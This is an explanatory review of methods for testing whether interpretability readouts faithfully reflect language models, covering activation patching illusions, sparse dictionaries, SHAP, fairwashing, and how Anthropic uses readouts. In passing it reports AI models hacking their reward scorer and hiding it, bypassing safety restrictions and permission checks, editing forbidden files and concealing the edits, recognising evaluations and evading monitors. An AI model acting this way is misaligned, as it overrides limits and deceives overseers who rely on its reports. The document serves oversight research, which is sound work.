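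Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor with the NLA could discover this without seeing the training data. But the describer began as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about those errors and could have been repeating what it had learned in training. NLAs for a later layer did not produce the relevant terms, which suggests that this was not the whole explanation. The activation seems to have affected the description, though the describer may have supplied some of the content.

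### True accounts and close rivals

Better evidence that describers read activations comes from activations that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations for single words, such as king − man + woman. Across four models, 80% to 87% of the explanations contained the expected word, here "queen", and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. For analogies where the activation for "woman" alone never led to "queen", the rate was still 77% to 82%. The describer may still have filled in part of the answer, since a language model can work out "queen" from a vector that means roughly "royal" and "female".

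They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of fine-tuned Taboo models. An NLA trained only on the original model recovered most of the secret words from the difference. This comes close to testing whether the NLA reads the words from the activations or guesses them, because the fine-tuned models were the only source of the words.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) treats the explanations as an emergent code, a private language of the kind two programs can develop when they have to communicate. If the describer swapped "dog" and "cat" in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction scores would not change, but a human reader would be misled. Denamganaï proves that the same holds for any consistent relabelling, so even a perfect score can't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings.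 The penalty on unusual wording makes such a drastic swap unlikely in practice.

Denamganaï also notes that the describer and the reconstructor are both fine-tuned copies of the monitored model. Because all three start with the same knowledge, the reconstructor may need only a vague hint to fill in what the text leaves out. A human reader or a different model may not be able to do the same.

To measure what an outside reader could learn, Denamganaï had a language model write one true account of each conversation and several rivals with one or two false details. A judge then ranked the accounts using the NLA's explanation. Some accounts look more believable than others whatever the evidence, so the judge also ranked them using evidence from the wrong conversation. The gain is

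(score with the right evidence − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence).

If the judge scores 0.40 with the wrong evidence and 0.52 with the right evidence, for example, the gain is 0.12/0.60, or 20%.

Methods that used the explanation or the activation were good at picking out which conversation an account described, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen2.5-7B. They were much worse at telling a true account from its close rivals. A language model judge gained 12% from the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% from those for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92% to 100% from the transcripts. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of only 19%. A private code shared by the describer and its reconstructor does not seem to be the main cause. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different NLA did no worse than the one trained with the describer. Gemma's own reconstructor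 had an advantage, but it still failed to separate the accounts well.

An auditor who has the transcript doesn't need an NLA to learn what the conversation contained. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether the explanations reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript doesn't show. Rerunning the model without the hint established whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in both models' activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could recover little about its influence. The probe had an advantage because it learned from examples in which the experimenter already knew whether the hint had mattered. Auditors looking for a hidden motive will rarely have such examples.

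## How can one test whether a readout still follows the model?

The basic test is to change the model in some cases, keep its behaviour fixed in others, and compare how often the readout changes in each. This shows whether the readout tracks the model at all. Showing what the model uses also requires an intervention, but interventions can mislead too, because an edit may produce its effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

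### A procedure for any tool

Suppose the developers of a customer-service chatbot want to rely on a dictionary feature labelled "refund request". The steps for testing it would also apply to a heat map, a probe or a written explanation.

1. Write down the claim that the readout should support. "The activation contains information about refunds" needs much less evidence than "the model uses this feature to decide whether to offer a refund".
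2. Change the model and see whether the readout responds. The developers could randomise some of the weights, or fine-tune the chatbot until it ignores refund requests.
3. Hold the model's behaviour fixed and see whether the readout stays the same. They could reword customers' messages and keep the versions that leave the chatbot's answers unchanged. A certified bound can sometimes cover a whole range of small changes at once.
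4. Refit the tool with another random seed or other training data. If the new dictionary has no such feature, the old one may be an accident of a single training run.
5. Run a null comparison, such as the same tool on a randomised model, or a dictionary with frozen random parts on the real one.
6. Predict the effect of an intervention, then check it in the original model. The developers might predict that switching the feature off will stop offers of refunds but leave answers about delivery times alone. If they try to remove a property altogether, a newly trained probe should confirm that it has gone.
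7. Test the tool on a model whose mechanism researchers already know.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to make the claim in step 1 precise. An explanation e should answer a set of questions about the model f, such as what f would output if someone set an activation to zero. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(q(f), e(q)),

where q(f) is the true answer, e(q) is the answer that the explanation implies, and D measures the difference between them. Probe accuracy fits this formula, but its questions are only about which label goes with an unedited activation, so it can't support a claim about editing. If even the best explanation of some type has a high error, that type doesn't suit the model. If several incompatible explanations have equally low errors, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Leaving out the hard questions doesn't help to choose between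 them, because it can only increase the number of explanations with a perfect score.

| Test | Failure it catches | What can make it mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim | Evidence for a weak claim presented as evidence for a strong one | A claim so narrow that almost any tool passes |
| Change the model | A readout that reflects the input or the tool instead of what the model learned | The change may leave the relevant computation intact, or other parts of the model may compensate |
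| Hold behaviour fixed | A readout that changes on its own or that someone can manipulate | The internal computation may have changed although the outputs did not |
| Refit the tool | Features that depend on the random seed or the training data | Every refit may repeat the same mistake |
| Null comparison | A score that the tool would earn without any learned structure | The null may remove too much structure or too little |
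| Intervention | A property that the model contains but doesn't use | The edit may activate a route that is normally idle |
| Known mechanism | A tool that misses the right answer even when there is one | The known model may be unlike ordinary ones |

Many of these checks take little compute. *Dead Salmons* points out that randomly rotating the activations, randomising one block of layers or shuffling the labels takes at most one pass through the model. Refitting a large dictionary takes much more compute.

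### An invented audit

Steps 2 and 3 are most informative together. Suppose an auditor collects 200 pairs of inputs. For each pair, she compares the model's outputs and the effects of a fixed set of interventions, then checks whether the readout's label changes.

| Model's output and intervention effects | Readout flips | Readout stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 (30%) | 105 | 150 |
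| Changed | 20 (40%) | 30 | 50 |
| All pairs | 65 | 135 | 200 |

The readout reveals very little about whether the model changed, even though it stays the same on 135 of the 200 pairs (67.5%). Before looking at the readout, the auditor knows that the model changed on 25% of pairs. That share is 31% (20/65) among pairs where the readout flips and 22% (30/135) among pairs where it stays the same. Someone who took every flip as a sign of change, and every stable readout as a sign of no change, would be correct on 125 pairs. Ignoring the readout and always answering "unchanged" would be correct on 150.

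Even this weak connection may be due to chance. The difference between the flip rates is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 25. If the same rates held in a sample of nearly 500 pairs, the interval would just exclude zero, but a flip would still raise the probability of a change only from 25% to 31%.

A much better tool could be about equally stable, so stability alone can't distinguish the two. If the better tool's readout flipped on 6 of the 150 unchanged pairs and 45 of the 50 changed ones, it would stay the same on 149 of the 200 pairs, or 74.5%. The model would then have changed in 88% of the pairs where the readout flipped, but in only 3% of those where it stayed the same.

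The auditor should therefore report both flip rates. The 88% also depends on how many changed pairs she included. If the model changed on only one pair in a hundred, only about 19% of the better tool's flips would correspond to a change in the model.

If the tool is only meant to describe activations, the 45 flips on unchanged pairs aren't necessarily errors, because the activations may have changed in ways that didn't show up in the outputs or in the interventions she chose.

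### Swapping values between two runs

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is the most demanding of the common interventions. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies part of the internal state from one run into the other.

Suppose someone believes that a network adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c. To test this, an experimenter can run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations thought to hold a + b with those from a run on (4, 5, 0), where a + b is 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. This is a stricter test than removing those activations because it checks for a specific answer, while removal would show only whether the network still answers correctly.

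Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. It is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, presents it as a common language for interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to the model's internal workings.

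A network may not store a + b in dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore often apply an alignment map, φ, which re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. They swap one or more of those coordinates and use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation. Distributed alignment search learns φ, usually a rotation, by adjusting it until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's. This method can find variables spread over many neurons, but it also trains φ directly to pass the test.

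### A direction the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. If v is a direction of length 1, swapping along it changes the activation h_B of one input to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v,

where h_A is the activation of the other input.

Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that returns its input unchanged. The input x gives the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because its activation is always zero, though a nonzero activation would change the output.

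The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two neurons equally. Swapping its value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for an input of 5, but it doesn't show that the network stores the input in this direction. The first neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the network normally ignores that difference. The swap changes the output only because it carries part of the difference into the second neuron, which is otherwise never active.

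The same thing happened in GPT-2 on a task where the model completes a sentence with either Mary or John, which requires information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They found another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared after a swap. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

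| Part swapped | Preference removed | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP layer holds 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on those dimensions. Swapping the whole layer should transfer any information about name order that the layer contributes, but it slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without the part that the attention heads known to choose the name could not read.

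The illusion can also persist on new data. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their directions on sentences with different names, objects and places. When they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This comparison is probably the best evidence against the original MLP direction, because random weights cannot have learned anything about names.

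The illusion also affects fact editing. ROME edits a fact by changing a layer's weights, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It often works on layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. In several layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing the activation along one direction. The effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

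### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test can reject a correct direction. Activations vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, they apply the test to the third neuron, which carries the signal. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

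That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction. If we stretch it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the output reaches 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it removes the loss. The misleading direction also passes once rescaled, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the test works, although the general point about disconnected parts still holds.

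They also argue that the GPT-2 result is too weak to matter, because the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The measure of removed preference can also be high when no answer changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost about half of its preference but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that removes half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

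Wu and colleagues' strongest objection is to the experiments on facts, which trained each direction on a single pair of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, so finding one reveals little about how the model recalls facts in general.

Much of the dispute is about the word "illusion", which matters less once the claim is stated explicitly. Both sides accept that the MLP direction can influence the model's preference. But the whole-layer swap and the random weights are good evidence against the stronger claim that this layer normally supplies the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places like the residual stream, through which all the information at a position must pass, and adding checks beyond the effect on the final answer.

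### When the map does the computing

Rotations are a fairly restrictive kind of alignment map. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this restriction, and without it the test loses its meaning. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

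- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at every layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself. It can identify the input from the activation, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and put it in the coordinate that the experimenter will swap. After the swap, the reverse map can output an activation from which the network will produce the algorithm's answer, so the network only stores the input and delivers the output.

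The experiments suggest that such maps are also easy to find. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "false" otherwise. With flexible maps, a network with random weights reached more than 80% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that compares each pair separately. For another algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% even in trained networks. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not flexible enough in that case. Training may therefore fail to find a map even when the theorem guarantees that one exists.

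Sutter and colleagues then used the task with two names on language models from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's actual ability much more closely than that of flexible maps, and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training. That makes linear maps seem more trustworthy, but the researchers say they can't justify this intuition formally.

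Limiting φ to linear functions does not completely solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) found spurious pathways using maps that rotate the activation and then linearly transform as few as two of the new coordinates. The three-neuron example needs only a rotation.

Testing a readout on new data catches some failures, but not all. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had memorised the names. But Makelov and colleagues' direction carried over to new names. Researchers therefore still need a null comparison, in which they train the same kind of map for the same amount of time on a randomised network. *Dead Salmons* adds that researchers usually report interchange accuracy as a single number, with no measure of uncertainty, and that two incompatible algorithms can both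 score high.

### SHAP scores and steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement among several tools is a good substitute for interventions. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 and a sparse dictionary at layer 7. They then trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the dictionary's features whether a sentence was positive. SHAP and two gradient methods scored each feature by its contribution to the probe's prediction.

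To measure real effects, they strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2, which is called steering. They recorded the change in the model's score for "wonderful" as the next word minus its score for "awful". These are the rank correlations between the attribution scores and the measured effects for 116 features:

| Probe | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
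| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the linear probe, SHAP and the gradient methods are mathematically identical. For the neural network, they correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they correlated with the measured effects. None of them predicted whether strengthening a feature would make GPT-2 favour "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's raw weights, the simplest measure, predicted this best.

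SHAP scores explain a probe's prediction about a sentence, whereas the intervention measured GPT-2's preference between two words. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". The low correlations are good evidence against using either measure as a guide to the other, but they don't show that SHAP described the probes badly. Writing down the claim should expose this kind of mismatch.

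The study also shows why an intervention test needs controls. Scores for an individual sentence at first seemed much better than scores averaged over many sentences. For the linear probe, individual scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of the effect of removing a feature, compared with −0.27 for average scores. But many features with high average scores were inactive in the sentence being tested, so removing them did nothing. Among active features alone, individual scores lost their advantage, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.29 for average scores. Individual scores were still better for the direction of the effect, but their correlation was weak, at 0.14 compared with −0.31.

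Finally, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested edits whose meaning they knew, adding an emotional clause to 100 neutral sentences and deleting the one emotional word from 100 others. They measured how well attribution scores identified the features whose activity had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A deleted word's features are also no longer active in the edited sentence, which may leave little for the attribution method to detect.

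### Models with known answers

With a known edit, researchers know what should change in the input, but not how the model should process it. To check the processing too, they need a model whose parts they know. The networks that computed absolute values and XOR, which exposed unfaithful transcoders, were such models, but they did not process language.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each position and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Sparse dictionaries assume exactly this structure, so the experimenters can check whether a dictionary finds the right vectors.

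They trained an SAE on the output of the middle MLP layer and a transcoder to imitate the same layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each true vector u they found the most similar learned direction r, then averaged over all N true vectors:

(1/N) Σᵤ maxᵣ cos(u, r).

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average similarity to the true vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

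The transcoder had the harder task because it never received the output it had to produce. Korznikov and colleagues think this is why it did better. An SAE can rebuild an output from any convenient set of directions, but a transcoder also has to predict from the input which directions should be active. The transcoder still did better with four or sixteen active features, with two other sparsity rules and across three random seeds, so its advantage doesn't depend on having exactly the same form as the layer it imitates.

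An average similarity of 0.709 is far from full recovery. It could mean that every vector was found roughly, or that half were found exactly and the others had a similarity of about 0.42. The measure also ignores learned directions that match none of the vectors. In this model's 256 dimensions, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.23, so the SAE's score is well above chance.

### Do results from built models carry over?

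A tool's failure on a purpose-built model probably generalizes to ordinary models better than a success does. The SAE trained on the Sparse Transformer had nearly ideal conditions, since the outputs were truly sparse and the SAE was set to the right number of features and the right number active at once. It could have learned the correct dictionary, but training did not find it. There is little reason to expect an SAE to do better on an ordinary model, where nobody knows the right settings or whether a correct dictionary exists.

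The transcoder's success is harder to extend to ordinary MLP layers, which have no rule that keeps only eight neurons active and whose neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller, ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons combined the roles of about 150 of the original neurons. A transcoder trained on such a layer might recover the original sparse features, the mixed neurons or neither. In large ordinary models, much of transcoders' faithfulness seems to come from features that copy single neurons.

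The answers in the Sparse Transformer are also only partly known. Its design determines which vectors add up to each output, but not what the neurons mean. The evidence for their meaning is an automated label score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. However, dictionaries with random parts have reached similar scores. The stories are also simple, and according to the paper, abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size.

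Another option is to plant a known behaviour in an ordinary model, as researchers did with the secret words in the game of Taboo. The rest of the model is then realistic, and the experimenters know what a tool should find. But they know only the behaviour they trained, not the mechanism the model learned for producing it. Narrow fine-tuning may also leave a stronger trace of a behaviour than ordinary training would, so a tool that finds planted behaviours may still miss natural ones.

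## What can an auditor or developer conclude from a readout?

A readout can usually suggest what to check next, but it can rarely show that a model has no hidden problem. How much more anyone can conclude depends on what they want to use the readout for and who produced it.

### What each use requires

| Use | What the readout has to do | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Point to real problems more often than guessing would | Someone wastes time on a false lead |
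| Debugging | Lead to a change that fixes the fault | The fault is still there when developers test again |
| Monitoring at scale | Miss few cases and raise few false alarms on the current model | Incidents go unnoticed, or staff stop reading the alerts |
| Certifying that something is absent | Respond to the problem in any form it might take | A dangerous model passes |
| Justifying a decision to the person affected | Describe what actually determined the decision | The person contests the wrong thing or follows useless advice |

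A readout can help developers debug a model even if parts of it are wrong, because they can check the suspected fault directly. For example, written explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations led its developers to badly translated training data. They could confirm the fault by reading the data.

In monitoring, a probe can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the property it detects, as long as that property keeps accompanying the behaviour. False alarms are a bigger difficulty, because the relevant behaviour can be rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety restrictions, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

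Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of such cases but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary completions. A million completions contain 100 cases. The monitor catches 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. A slower second check can sort through the alerts, but it can't recover the ten cases the monitor missed.

### Why an all-clear needs more trust

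Suppose a dictionary feature labelled "concealment" becomes active while a coding model edits files. A developer can read the model's commands to see whether it hid anything. If it did, the commands are evidence of it whether or not the label is right. If the feature stays inactive, the developer has no particular command to check, and the conclusion that the model hid nothing depends entirely on how reliably the feature responds to concealment.

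Let p be the probability of a hidden problem before anyone runs the tool, s the share of such problems that the tool detects, and f the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. If the tool finds nothing, the probability of a problem is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If the prior probability of a problem (p) and the tool's false-positive rate (f) are both 10%, a negative result from a tool that detects 95% of problems lowers the probability of a problem to 0.6%. If the tool detects only half of problems, the probability falls to 5.8%, and if it detects a fifth, to 9.0%. Nobody knows the detection rate (s) for problems that arise naturally, because measuring it would require models already known to have them. Developers can estimate it using behaviours they have planted, but these may be easier to find than natural ones.

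Running several tools helps only if they fail in different cases. Three tools that each miss half of all problems will together miss one in eight if their failures are independent, but they will still miss half if they all miss the same problems. A probe, a dictionary and a describer that read the same layer could all miss something the model represents elsewhere.

A positive finding has no advantage over an all-clear if nobody can check it. If a describer reports that a model privately disapproves of a request, but the model would behave the same way whether or not it did, a reader has to trust the tool completely.

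### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where the people who produce an explanation and the people who receive it want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A team debugging its own model is in a cooperative setting. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial one, and has no incentive to give the customer a revealing explanation because it knows the customer may use it to contest the decision.

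The bank can choose among many defensible explanations without tampering with anything. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same income prediction for the same person. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while DiCE attributed the most to the ninth. They also looked at counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been 10,000 higher". In a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 of these.

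The explanation also depends on the choice of classifier. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations for the predictions they agreed on. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit classifier also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

SHAP also depends on whom it compares a person with. For a linear model that fills in missing features independently, the score for feature i is

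wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ in the reference group).

In the earlier loan example, gender had a weight of 0.9 and a value of −1 for women and 1 for men. Compared with an equal mix of men and women, a woman's gender gets a score of −0.9. Compared with other women, it gets a score of 0.9 × (−1 + 1) = 0. Both scores are correct, but only the comparison with the mixed group reveals the discrimination.

An auditor can remove some of this freedom by fixing the method, its settings and the reference group before the bank produces any explanations. She would still have little basis to object to the bank's choice of classifier. Bordt and colleagues conclude that she should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions. She needs access to the model to check that an explanation matches it, and with that access she can look for discrimination directly, using her own data.

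That argument is convincing for explanations the bank supplies, but weaker for tools the auditor runs herself, because these can help her choose which of thousands of possible tests to run first. Bordt and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that her tests may resemble explanation methods as long as she designs them.

With language models, the developer usually controls the weights, the training data and the interpretability tools, so an outside evaluator often receives readouts that the developer chose and produced. The model's training can also affect the readout. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

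### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means explaining an unfair model with something that looks fairer. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues studied it in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) using surrogates, which are simple models, such as a short list of rules, that imitate a complicated one. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of people for whom it gives the same decision as the original model.

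High fidelity doesn't rule out fairwashing. Some surrogates with less than half of the original model's unfairness still agreed with it on more than 92% of people in a dataset about income, 96% in one about bank marketing, 81% in one about reoffending and 90% in one about credit default.

Suppose a model accepts 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it rejects 50 of the men the model accepted and accepts 50 of the women the model rejected. Its fidelity is 90%, but it accepts 250 men and 250 women, so it shows no gap.

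With two groups of equal size, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on a share d of people can misstate the gap in acceptance rates by up to 2d. The error can be larger when one group is a minority. If that group makes up 10% of the population, disagreement on just 1% of people can shift the gap by 10 percentage points. An auditor should therefore measure fidelity within each group. Better still, she can calculate the real gap from the same model decisions she needs to measure fidelity.

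Aïvodji and colleagues tested two ways to detect a manipulated explanation. They checked whether it fit badly for people outside the original complaint, and whether it stopped fitting when the company updated its model. Neither test was reliable, because fidelity was comparable on new people and on other models. They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high enough fidelity. In the example, a fidelity of 90% is compatible with any gap from 0 to 40 points, so an explanation showing no gap is almost no evidence of fairness.

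Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, can never certify that the model applies the same criteria to everyone. For example, two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute might both get a loan, while the explanations show debt counting more heavily against one of them. Deciding whether group membership caused that difference requires causal assumptions that the data alone cannot supply.

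In their survey, they cite a theorem by Anders and colleagues as proof that no such method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. That overstates the theorem, which covers only gradient maps and describes a problem that projection can remedy. The causal objection doesn't depend on the theorem, though, and applies even when nobody is trying to deceive.

### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that automate certain decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", and it lets people contest those decisions. An accompanying recital mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals do not have the same binding force as the articles. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that neither the GDPR nor the draft AI Act made clear what an explanation had to contain technically. They also pointed out that the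 usual reasons for requiring explanations, to build trust and to let people challenge decisions, assume that the explanations are true.

The law has since become somewhat clearer. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A plausible but false account would not meet that standard. But neither the Act nor the judgment defines how to measure an explanation's faithfulness or how much error is acceptable.

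The court also indicated that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Anyone with access to the model can check such a counterfactual by running the altered case. But if a person has more than 100 valid counterfactuals, the organisation can give a true one and leave out those that reveal discrimination.

### How Anthropic uses readouts

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how a laboratory combines readouts with other evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Third-party notes titled *White-Box Interpretability* list features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", and report that researchers used gradients to identify the causally important features.

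The newsletter kenhuangus describes cases in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, but they added fairly little because the altered history is already good evidence of concealment. Such features would be more useful when the model's text doesn't reveal the rule-breaking. *Section 4a*, from the same set of notes, reports that they were regularly active during rule-breaking even when the written reasoning showed no sign of it.

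In June, Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos 5, saying its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware some reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. This is harder to confirm, because the model could represent an action as forbidden without this affecting its behavior. The claim would be better supported if suppressing that representation changed how often the model took such actions.

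To study evaluation awareness, Anthropic looked in a model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour changed, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. The technology site allthings.how reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

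This is better evidence than the features alone, because it suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look more honest than it would be elsewhere. But suppression could also have disturbed something else that keeps the model honest, so an auditor would need to compare the result with the effect of suppressing other directions of similar strength.

The September card presents its analyses of the model's internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. This is a sensible role because the analyses can reveal a weakness in the behavioural tests without having to replace them.

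### What supports the all-clear

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training deliberately designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. On each of these grounds alone, it rates misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the overall conclusion depends partly on how independent the grounds are. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

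The report also defines misalignment as a property of a model's computation, which may not be observable in its behaviour. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The definition depends on what a reasonable person would think with full understanding, perhaps gained through "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Today's readouts can therefore support a judgement that misalignment is unlikely, but they cannot establish whether a model is misaligned by this definition.

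Recent changes in Anthropic's confidence came from model behaviour. In its September card, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's summary, one of the report's general claims was that Anthropic's assessment, which drew partly on interpretability investigations, had found no evidence of dangerous goals. METR, which had access to an unredacted version, judged that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. A favourable judgement of how a developer presents its evidence is weaker support than an evaluator's own measurements.

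Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed in November that misalignment risk remained low for the next model. But he also described the company's judgements about risk categories as ultimately "a function of vibes", because nobody had specified which results would change them. Readouts have the same problem if a developer doesn't say beforehand what finding would stop a release, because an outsider can't tell how much reassurance to take from a readout that finds no problems.

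### Building the explanation into the model

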